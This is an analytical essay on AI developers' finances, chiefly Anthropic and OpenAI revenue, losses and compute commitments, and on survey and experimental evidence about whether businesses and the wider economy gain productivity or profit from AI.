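Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue, more than five times Amazon's rate of loss in 1999.

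Then revenue took off:

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | loss |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | loss |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic made a profit in only one of the past seven quarters, the second quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, its operating loss was $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue, or less than 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Until the autumn, nearly everyone had to judge Anthropic by its 2025 accounts, which were badly out of date.

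Most of the improvement came from compute, the computing power Anthropic rents to train and run its models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion from $10.6 billion. They included $5 billion for compute rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company prefers an adjusted figure that also excludes share-based pay, and on that basis its profit was 15 percent of revenue, down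 from 19 percent. Excluding the donations seems fair, but excluding share-based pay is more generous, because employees would presumably want cash instead.

Headlines about Anthropic often gave a much larger loss. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of what it owes the lenders, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The same thing happened in 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion net loss, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). These charges don't show whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of AI.

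Anthropic's cash flow is a better guide. Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so it spent only $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026. An operating profit therefore means that its customers have covered the rent on other companies' data centres. That rent may not cover the cost of the data centres themselves, depending on how much the owners charge and for how long.

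Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and MarketWatch reports that $447.5 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, more than the company was earning in the autumn of 2026. To keep compute at about half of revenue, as in its profitable quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $210 billion a year.

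Anthropic's compute contracts came to $630 billion in the original October filing, and Tully reports that it can't cancel 70 percent of that, even if sales disappoint. Its revenue is less secure. Five customers provide about a quarter of it, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its rules.

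Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent every quarter, it would still be almost five times as large after a year. The research group Epoch AI expects developers' growth to slow eventually as they approach the size of the largest companies, but calls the acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing".

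### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The writer Ed Zitron made these figures public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI lost $1.60 per dollar of revenue, slightly less than Anthropic did that year.

The two companies' revenues have since diverged. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November 2026 with $50 billion of annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target. Revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Insiders attributed the slowdown to customers not increasing their spending after the disappointing debut of OpenAI's newest model. *OpenAI's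 revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also covers the slowdown. OpenAI responds that its advertising business is growing rapidly and that it sees new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity.

Two flat months are too few to show a trend, but OpenAI is less able to absorb them than Anthropic. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Revenue of $50 billion a year is about $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Compute alone would then use up everything OpenAI earns from customers.

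Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it isn't money that a company has already earned. Suppose a company earns $3 billion in July, $4 billion in August and $5 billion in September. Multiplying the quarter by four gives $48 billion, while multiplying September by twelve gives $60 billion. Sacra put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October, but four times its third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. OpenAI uses another method, which combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Comparing annualized figures from different companies is therefore risky, although differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between $80 billion and $50 billion.

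### Profit on each model, loss in each year

AI developers use their computers both to answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference, and to train new models. Anthropic's figure of two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute includes both uses. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI services brought in perhaps $100 billion for the American industry in 2025. Its analysts think this was easily enough to pay for inference, but not also for the training, salaries and other costs of developing new models.

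A developer can be in that position even if every model it releases is a success. For example, a developer might release a model every year, each costing three times as much to train as the last. Each model brings in three times its training cost, and a third of that revenue goes on serving customers. The first model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $1 billion over its life. But the developer trains the model's $3 billion successor in the same year that it earns this money.

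| Year | Revenue from current model | Cost of serving customers | Cost of training next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $9 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $27 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion | +$9 billion |

The developer loses money in the first three years because training costs triple each year, while each model earns only twice what it cost to train. In the fourth year it spends $9 billion on another model instead of tripling its training budget again, and makes a large profit. People who are optimistic about OpenAI have something like this in mind. They think the company is choosing to lose money so it can keep growing, and could end the losses by growing more slowly.

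The table assumes that every model succeeds. If the $9 billion model had brought in no more than its predecessor, the developer would have earned $6 billion from it after serving costs and not recovered its training cost. Customers don't automatically spend more on a newer model. OpenAI's revenue, for example, has been flat since its last release.

A developer may also not be free to slow down its training. If its rivals keep training larger models, its customers can leave. Some can also switch to cheaper open-source models, and Bernstein and Cummings point out that large firms such as AT&T are moving more of their work to them. A developer that has to keep training just to keep its customers should count training as a running cost, like rent. Anthropic made a profit in one quarter even with the cost of developing new models included in its operating expenses, but OpenAI hasn't come close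 to doing so.

### Counting the same dollar twice

The combined AI revenue of every company in the industry is too high a figure to compare with what they have spent, because AI companies are some of each other's biggest customers.

Say a business pays Amazon $100 to use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon keeps $20 and passes $80 to Anthropic, which spends $40 of it on renting Amazon's computers. Anthropic has revenue of $80. Amazon has $40 from renting out the computers, plus either $20 or the full $100 from the sale, depending on how it accounts for sales on another company's behalf. The two companies' combined revenue is either $140 or $220, although only $100 came from outside the industry.

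The split in this example is invented, but the arrangement is common. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, argues in *The AI Demand Bubble*, on Where's Your Ed At, that hyperscalers also feed revenue back to OpenAI and Anthropic by reselling their models. The developers pay the hyperscalers large sums too. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

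OpenAI has budgeted $50 billion for compute in 2026, and Anthropic spent more than $17 billion on compute and infrastructure in nine months, which adds up to at least $67 billion. If all of it went to the six companies that Bernstein and Cummings studied, it would be more than a third of their AI revenue this year. The true share is lower because some of the money must go to other suppliers, but these two customers still account for a lot of the hyperscalers' AI business.

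This matters mainly because those two customers don't pay entirely out of their own sales. OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, and investors make up the difference. Bernstein and Cummings note that the investors in both developers include hyperscalers and Nvidia. When a hyperscaler buys a stake in a developer and the developer spends the money on that hyperscaler's computers, the hyperscaler in effect records its own money as revenue. Bernstein and Cummings call such revenue circular and say that leaving it out would raise the amount the companies still have to earn.

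Both sides get something real from the arrangement. The hyperscaler gets a stake in a company that may become very valuable, and the developer gets computers that it uses. But if the developer lost its customers to cheaper rivals, the hyperscaler would lose a customer and its stake would lose value at the same time.

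## Do the companies using AI earn a return?

Global Finance's *AI’s Elusive Returns* finds that many companies report benefits from AI, but most have yet to make a return on what they spent. An insurer that saved $1 million in wages using software that cost $1.5 million, for example, would have benefited but still be $500,000 worse off. The sellers' accounts don't show whether the companies that buy AI gain more from it than they pay.

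### What executives have noticed

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank run three of the survey panels, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. Members of the American and British panels are unpaid, and recruiters confirm their identities by telephone. This helps keep out impostors, who made up as many as 80 percent of respondents to some paid online surveys in research the paper cites.

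| Percent | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78 | 71 | 65 | 59 | 69 |
| No effect on productivity in the past three years | 91 | 89 | 91 | 79 | 89 |
| No effect on employment in the past three years | 89 | 89 | 95 | 81 | over 90 |
| Average productivity gain expected over the next three years | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

People sometimes quote a figure lower than nine in ten because an earlier abstract of *Firm Data on AI* put the share of firms seeing no effect at "over 80%".

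The 89 percent who saw no effect on productivity include firms that don't use AI. If all of these non-users, 31 percent of firms, answered "no effect", the other 58 points came from the 69 percent that do use AI. In that case, about five in six users saw no effect.

Australian firms use AI the least, but their executives were more than twice as likely as American ones to report an effect on productivity. I wouldn't read much into this difference, because the Australian sample is small, at 602 firms, and weights every firm equally, while the other three samples give more weight to firms with more employees.

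The executives could report a small change (under 5 percent) or a large one (over 5 percent). To estimate the average effect, Yotzov and colleagues counted these as 2.5 and 7.5 percent. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over three years and had barely changed employment.

The same method gives the forecast for the next three years. A quarter of firms expect a small gain in productivity and 12 percent expect a large one:

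$$0.25 \times 2.5\% + 0.12 \times 7.5\% \approx 1.5\%$$

The few firms that expect a loss bring the average down to 1.4 percent. That figure depends a lot on the assumed gain of 7.5 percent for firms that answered "more than 5 percent", since that answer has no upper limit. If those firms expected gains of 15 percent, the average would be about 2.3 percent. Even so, 60 percent of firms expect no effect on productivity by about the end of 2028.

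Executives also expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. In a separate survey, about 3,000 American workers expected a smaller gain in productivity, 0.9 percent, and a 0.5 percent rise in employment.

These forecasts may not be reliable. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their panels have a good record of predicting their own sales. But in one pair of the paper's charts, firms whose forecasts of sales growth were 10 percentage points higher than other firms' grew only about 5 points faster. Forecasting the effect of a new technology is surely harder than forecasting next year's sales. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 percent said it had.

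Executives are well placed to know their company's sales and headcount, but they can't easily separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened over three years. Most of them wouldn't notice if AI raised sales per employee by half a percent, so an answer of "no effect" in this survey means no effect large enough to notice.

The survey also doesn't measure returns directly, because it covers the volume of sales per employee and not profit or the cost of AI. A company that replaces an outside translation agency with AI will make more profit without selling any more per employee. The answers also come from a period of light use, when the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and 28 percent of them didn't use it at all. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown more than eightfold since the end of 2025, so businesses were buying far less AI when they answered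 the survey than by the autumn of 2026.

### Do 18 percent of companies use AI, or 89 percent?

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. For the United States alone, Yotzov and colleagues found 78 percent, while the Census Bureau's survey of businesses found 18 percent at almost the same time. The AI Index reports 88 percent of organizations, the same as McKinsey found in 2025. McKinsey's latest survey found 89 percent (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

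| Survey | Share using AI | What counts as using AI | Whose answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, December 2025 | 18 percent | Use in the previous two weeks | Every business equally |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms, November 2025 | 78 percent | Any of a list of technologies, including robotics | Firms in proportion to their employees |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 89 percent | Regular use in at least one business function | 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations |

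Company size explains part of the gap. Most American businesses are tiny, and the Census Bureau's headline figure counts a hairdresser the same as Walmart. In early 2024, the bureau's survey found that 5 percent of businesses used AI, or 9 percent when weighted by employment. If weighting raised the 18 percent figure by the same proportion, it would be about 32 percent, still far below 78 percent.

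The rest presumably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. An executive who sees "text generation using large language models" on a list may tick it because someone in marketing uses ChatGPT, but might answer no to a general question about whether the business uses AI. McKinsey's respondents also work for unusually large organizations, with at least 595 of the 1,719 at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. And people who answer a consultancy's questions about AI are probably more interested in it than most.

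All three figures can be right, but only the lowest is a reasonable estimate of the share of businesses that use AI. The higher two are closer to the share of people who work at an organization that uses it. None of them measures how much a company uses AI. In McKinsey's survey, 44 percent of respondents said their organization had begun to scale AI across the enterprise, about half the share who said it used AI in any part of the business. If only one team at a company uses a chatbot, the effect is unlikely to be visible in annual profit.

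### "Zero financial payoff"

Published accounts, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people noticed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global, used them in October 2026 to argue that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. The phrase, from Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, spread quickly.

Slok compares profit margins, or profit as a share of sales, at seven technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, reports that the giants' margins rose from about 15 percent to 25 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the other companies stayed around 10 percent. Radar Digital (2026),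 in *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies*, reports that by October the giants' margins were approaching 30 percent and the others' were still close to 10 percent.

Slok doesn't specify which kind of "profit margins" he means, but the levels suggest net margins, which are calculated after interest and tax. Operating margins, calculated before both, are usually higher. Rising interest costs can lower a company's net margin even when its operations are improving.

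The split between the seven and the 493 is also a rough way to separate sellers of AI from buyers, because the 493 include Broadcom, Micron and Oracle, which all make money from the boom. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) avoids this problem by looking at sectors one at a time. Margins have stayed near 6 percent in consumer staples and near 8 percent in consumer discretionary (things people can put off buying, such as cars), and in health care they have halved since 2015. Slok finds some improvement elsewhere but attributes it to an ordinary cyclical recovery.

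The health care figure shows why margins are a poor way to judge AI. Margins began falling in 2015 and ChatGPT didn't exist until late 2022, so much of the fall must have other causes. If AI had saved hospitals and insurers a little money since then, rising costs elsewhere could easily have hidden the savings.

Competition can hide even a large saving. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million, so its margin is 10 percent. AI cuts its costs by $2 million. What happens next depends on its rivals:

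| | Sales | Costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million | 10 percent |
| The company keeps the saving | $100 million | $88 million | $12 million | 12 percent |
| Rivals save as much, and prices fall 2 percent | $98 million | $88 million | $10 million | 10.2 percent |

In the last row, the technology works just as well as in the row above, but customers get the benefit. An economist looking at margins would see almost no effect. The company might still be right to buy AI, because if its rivals cut their prices and it couldn't cut its costs, its profit would fall to $8 million.

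When companies pass savings on to customers, margins stay flat, but the same staff should still produce more. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the *volume* of sales per employee, and nine in ten saw no change in that either. So at least up to January 2026, competition was probably not hiding a large gain from AI outside technology.

A small gain could easily be too small to see on Slok's charts. If wages are a third of a company's costs, the average productivity gain of 0.29 percent that executives reported would save about 0.1 percent of costs. That would raise a profit margin of 10 percent to about 10.1 percent, before the company paid for any AI. "Zero" is too strong, but the accounts make it unlikely that companies outside technology have made large savings and kept them as profit.

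Jeremy Pearce, a New York Fed economist, found what looks like the opposite about a week before Slok's October note. Nordqvist (2026), in *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered*, reports Pearce's finding that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at US public companies grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.7 percent a year in the 2010s. Operating margins rose from about 16 to 18 percent. But Pearce's figures include the technology giants, and the margins give the most weight to the companies with the largest sales. The period also starts three years before ChatGPT. Pearce and Slok can both be right, and neither set of figures isolates the effect of AI.

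*AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* (Slok, 2026) argues that software companies can adopt AI almost overnight, while hospitals, banks and manufacturers first have to reorganize their work and satisfy regulators. It warns that investors have paid for quick results.

Slok also claims in his October note that mainstream companies are already pulling back. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes a passage on how these companies now see spending on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, as "a cost center that weighs on margins." Surveys give this claim only limited support. Tinkoff and colleagues found in May and June that one organization in five had limited its use of AI because of running costs, but 60 percent of respondents expected their organizations to spend more over the next year.

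### Where the 95 percent came from

For much of 2025, the best-known figure in this debate was that 95 percent of companies had got no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by MIT researchers. The report drew on 150 interviews with executives, a survey and other sources, according to Gizmodo's *The AI Report That's Spooking Wall Street*, which suggests the report may have set off a small fall in technology shares.

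People have since repeated the number with different meanings. Gizmodo applies it to pilot programmes, which are small trials a company runs before committing itself, while Rogelberg applies it to companies. If ten companies each run ten pilots and one pilot succeeds at each company, 90 percent of the pilots have failed, but every company has had a success.

The MIT report's own figures were less dramatic than either version. It found that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated AI tools built around their particular work, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into full use. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore went on to full use. Most of the other 95 percent had never run a pilot, so they can hardly be counted as having tried AI and failed.

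The test of success was demanding too. According to Smart AI Trends (2026), a project counted as a failure if it hadn't produced measurable financial returns within six months. Many ordinary software projects would fail that test. A project can also save money that nobody measures, particularly when it saves many employees a few minutes at a time.

The sample is also weak, because executives who agree to an interview about AI aren't a random selection of executives. Even if they were, 5 percent of 150 is seven or eight companies, so a few different answers would have changed the headline. Rogelberg's description of the study as "seminal and controversial" seems fair. It was an early sign that pilots were struggling, but a poor estimate of how many companies profit from AI. It was also well over a year old by the end of 2026.

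### What newer surveys found

Results from more recent surveys are better, but still not good. In the strongest of them, McKinsey's from May and June 2026, 37 percent of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's operating profit to AI. Only 6 percent were what McKinsey calls high performers, who credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and described its value as significant.

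Both shares were about the same as in 2025, although companies were using more AI. Some companies could have earned more from AI without changing the 37 percent, because a company that made $1 million in 2025 and $10 million in 2026 counts once in each year. But if many companies had made that kind of progress, the group of high performers should have grown, and it didn't.

Even high performers may not be gaining much. A company with $1 billion of sales and $100 million of operating profit would meet McKinsey's threshold if AI contributed $5 million, or half a percent of sales. If 6 percent of companies gained that much and the others gained nothing, the average margin would rise by 0.03 percentage points. McKinsey's results are therefore compatible with Slok's finding that margins are flat.

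In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents see a gain in profit, while only about 11 percent of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* report any effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. The results differ because the surveys used different measures and McKinsey surveyed larger organizations several months later. McKinsey also asked people at every level, some of whom have probably never seen the company's accounts. I'd trust the central banks' panels more for the typical firm and McKinsey's survey more for large companies that have taken AI seriously.

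Other surveys mostly fall between these two. Weiss Ratings' *Experts Ask, ‘Where's the AI Payoff?’* cites a survey published in January 2026 in which 56 percent of 4,454 chief executives had seen no significant financial benefit from AI over the previous year. In an April survey of 2,400 executives and employees, also covered by Weiss Ratings, 29 percent reported significant returns from generative AI. Writer, one of the two firms behind the April survey, sells AI software to businesses, so it had no obvious reason to understate the figure.

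PitchBook cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Bain as a sign of disappointing results, because 40 percent of the companies tracking their AI spending had saved less than 10 percent. Nobody can work out the return from that figure without knowing what the percentage refers to and what the AI cost. At a company with costs of $90 million and a profit of $10 million, cutting all costs by 5 percent would raise profit by 45 percent. If the 5 percent saving applied only to one small department, it might not cover the price of the software.

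Bain also found that 90 percent of respondents whose AI investments had fallen short planned to raise their AI budgets anyway. Slok expects companies to cut spending if returns don't come quickly, but so far most seem more patient. Their patience isn't evidence that the spending will pay off, since a company may keep spending because its rivals do.

The widest gap in McKinsey's survey is between workers' productivity and their employers' profits. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit. One possible reason is that when an employee on a fixed salary finishes a report two hours early, profit doesn't rise until the employer uses those hours to sell more or employ fewer people.

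The time AI saves often leads to neither more strategic work nor staff cuts. Rogelberg reports that 42 percent of about 12,000 workers surveyed by Boston Consulting Group said regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week, a fifth of a normal working week. Most had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half weren't using it for more strategic work. In McKinsey's survey, 14 percent reported AI-related staff reductions. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports consistent findings from the New York Fed's regional business surveys.

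### The companies that do gain

Companies report savings most often in high-volume work that they already measure closely. Among McKinsey's respondents whose organizations use AI in supply chain management, about 41 percent said it had lowered costs there over the past year. The figures for customer service operations and manufacturing were nearly as high. Most of these savings were 10 percent or less. Revenue gains were most common in marketing and sales, where 37 percent reported an increase, usually of no more than 5 percent.

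Some companies save money by not buying software. Nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one purchase because it could build the product itself with AI coding tools. Those savings are a return on AI for these companies, but software vendors lose the sales, so the gain across all companies is smaller than the savings.

High performers differ from other organizations mainly in how much they change, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. Nearly three-quarters have fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of other organizations. They are also twice as likely to have a defined way of measuring what AI achieves, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on it. About 80 percent of both groups use AI to become more efficient, but most high performers also use it to grow or to create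 new products.

The survey doesn't show that copying the high performers would bring other companies the same results. It includes only 92 high performers, and they qualify based on their own estimates of how much AI has helped. A respondent who is enthusiastic about AI may credit it with more of the profit and also describe the company's leadership and planning more favorably. Successful companies can also afford to spend more on technology, so some of the spending may be a result of their success.

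A case study of a single company can show what surveys leave out, such as how much a project cost and how long it took. But published cases may not be typical, because companies tend to publicize their successes and journalists tend to favor spectacular failures. One of the more useful cases, which fits neither description, comes from Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, who studied how the digital services company Ricoh used AI for routine administrative work on insurance claims. According to Rogelberg, Ricoh paid outside consultants about $500,000 and spent $200,000 a month on AI fees, and the work cost three times as much as having employees do it by hand. The division shrank only from 44 people to 39, but its productivity eventually tripled.

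Whether that was worth it depends on how many claims there were to process. At three times the old productivity, 39 people can do what used to take 117. If Ricoh had enough new business to keep everyone busy, it avoided hiring another 78 people, who would have cost about $4.7 million a year, assuming $60,000 per employee. The AI fees came to $2.4 million, so the project would have paid for itself.

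If the number of claims stayed the same, Ricoh saved only five salaries, or $300,000 a year. Its $2.4 million in fees would probably have been lower with fewer claims, but they would have had to fall by seven-eighths to match that saving. Cutting the division to the 15 people it then needed would have saved more, but still only $1.7 million. With fees at $2.4 million, a company in that position would have done better to keep its 44 employees and not buy the AI.

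## Do time savings at work show up in national productivity?

AI saves a lot of time on some kinds of work. The AI Index from Stanford HAI puts the gains at 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output, but describes the evidence for the whole economy as "early and mixed". US output per hour has grown faster since the end of 2019 than it did in the 2010s. Economists disagree about how much of that growth, if any, comes from AI.

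### What the experiments measured

The customer-support figure comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of nearly 5,200 support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, starting in 2020, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had it resolved 15 percent more problems an hour (14 percent in an earlier draft of the paper). Beginners gained the most and the best agents gained very little, probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and suggested similar replies to everyone else.

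The software figure comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which combines three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers randomly chosen to get an assistant that completes code as they type finished 26 percent more tasks than the others, though the margin of error is wide, at roughly 6 to 46 percent. The trials mostly counted bundles of code that developers submitted for review, so a developer who split the same work into smaller bundles would have looked more productive.

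Some gains in short writing tasks were even larger. Wells describes an online experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who gave 453 college-educated people tasks typical of their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher. They were also twice as likely to report using ChatGPT in their real jobs two weeks later. But the tasks could be done online in one sitting, without the knowledge of a particular employer or its customers that most jobs require.

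All three results are old for this field. The support assistant predates ChatGPT, and the other experiments took place in 2022 and 2023.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects and had them do 246 real tasks on those projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

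METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, while new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the plausible range runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second. METR thought both figures probably understated the time saved. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for that reason. Those were presumably the tasks where AI helps most. As AI gets more useful, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it.

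Even the later METR trial used models that are now well out of date. Carollo and colleagues cite METR's finding that new models can complete longer and longer programming tasks, but they caution that it's hard to translate such capabilities into productivity at work. Today's gains in programming are probably larger than the ones METR measured, though this may not be true everywhere. Rinehart (2026) pointed out in June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the quality of people's work can stagnate or get worse when a task is beyond a model's abilities or when they rely on AI too much.

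The first METR trial is also a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they misjudged their time as badly as METR's programmers did, the real saving could be much smaller.

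Even if the seven hours are real, they may not lead to more results. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Suppose a laboratory comes up with 10 ideas a month and can test 8. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 20, the laboratory still tests 8, and its backlog grows by 12 a month instead of 2. The scientists save time on every idea, but the laboratory produces no more results unless it gets better at choosing which 8 to test.

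### How to add the savings up

Economists have a simple rule for turning savings on particular tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of all costs in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving in those tasks}$$

Productivity in this rule means total factor productivity. The logic is that cutting the cost of something by a tenth frees a tenth of the people and equipment that used to produce it, and they can produce something else.

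As a rough example, suppose the United States has 3 million customer-support agents who each cost their employers $60,000 a year and 2 million software developers who each cost $180,000, and that all of them get the gains found in the experiments. An agent who handles 15 percent more problems an hour spends 13 percent less time on each (1 − 1/1.15).

| | Total cost | Share of a $30 trillion economy | Cost saving | Gain for the economy |
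|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | $180 billion | 0.6 percent | 13 percent | 0.08 percent |
| Software development | $360 billion | 1.2 percent | 21 percent | 0.25 percent |
| Both | $540 billion | 1.8 percent | | 0.33 percent |

These are two of the occupations where the evidence for AI is strongest, and the example assumes that everyone in them uses it. Together they would give national productivity a one-time increase of a third of one percent. Spread over five years, that would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

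The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied the same rule to the whole economy in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The estimate has four inputs:

1. About 20 percent of the work in the US economy consists of tasks that AI could affect.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work.
3. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks. This is the average of the 40 percent that Noy and Zhang found and the 14 percent in the early draft of the customer-support study.
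4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the saving on their total cost is about 14.4 percent.

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu first estimated a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. He then assumed smaller savings on harder tasks, where a good result is less clearly defined, which lowered the estimate to below 0.55 percent.

The second input is the weakest. It comes from a study of whether computer vision systems, which interpret images, would be worth their price. Chatbots and coding tools have different costs, and prices have changed a lot since the study. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. That makes them nine times as efficient after two years, so many tasks that weren't worth giving to AI in 2024 may well be now.

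MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with another from 2024, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They used the same formula but chose different inputs, and their middle estimate was about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. It doesn't take wild assumptions to get from one to the other:

| Work that AI could affect | Part of it where AI is profitable | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
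|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 23 percent | 14.4 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 20 percent | 60 percent | 14.4 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 14.4 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 25 percent | 7.5 percent |

The first row is Acemoglu's and the others are illustrations. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about a few of them produce a very large disagreement about the result. Wells reports a forecast nearer the low end from Alexander Arnon of the Wharton School, who expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

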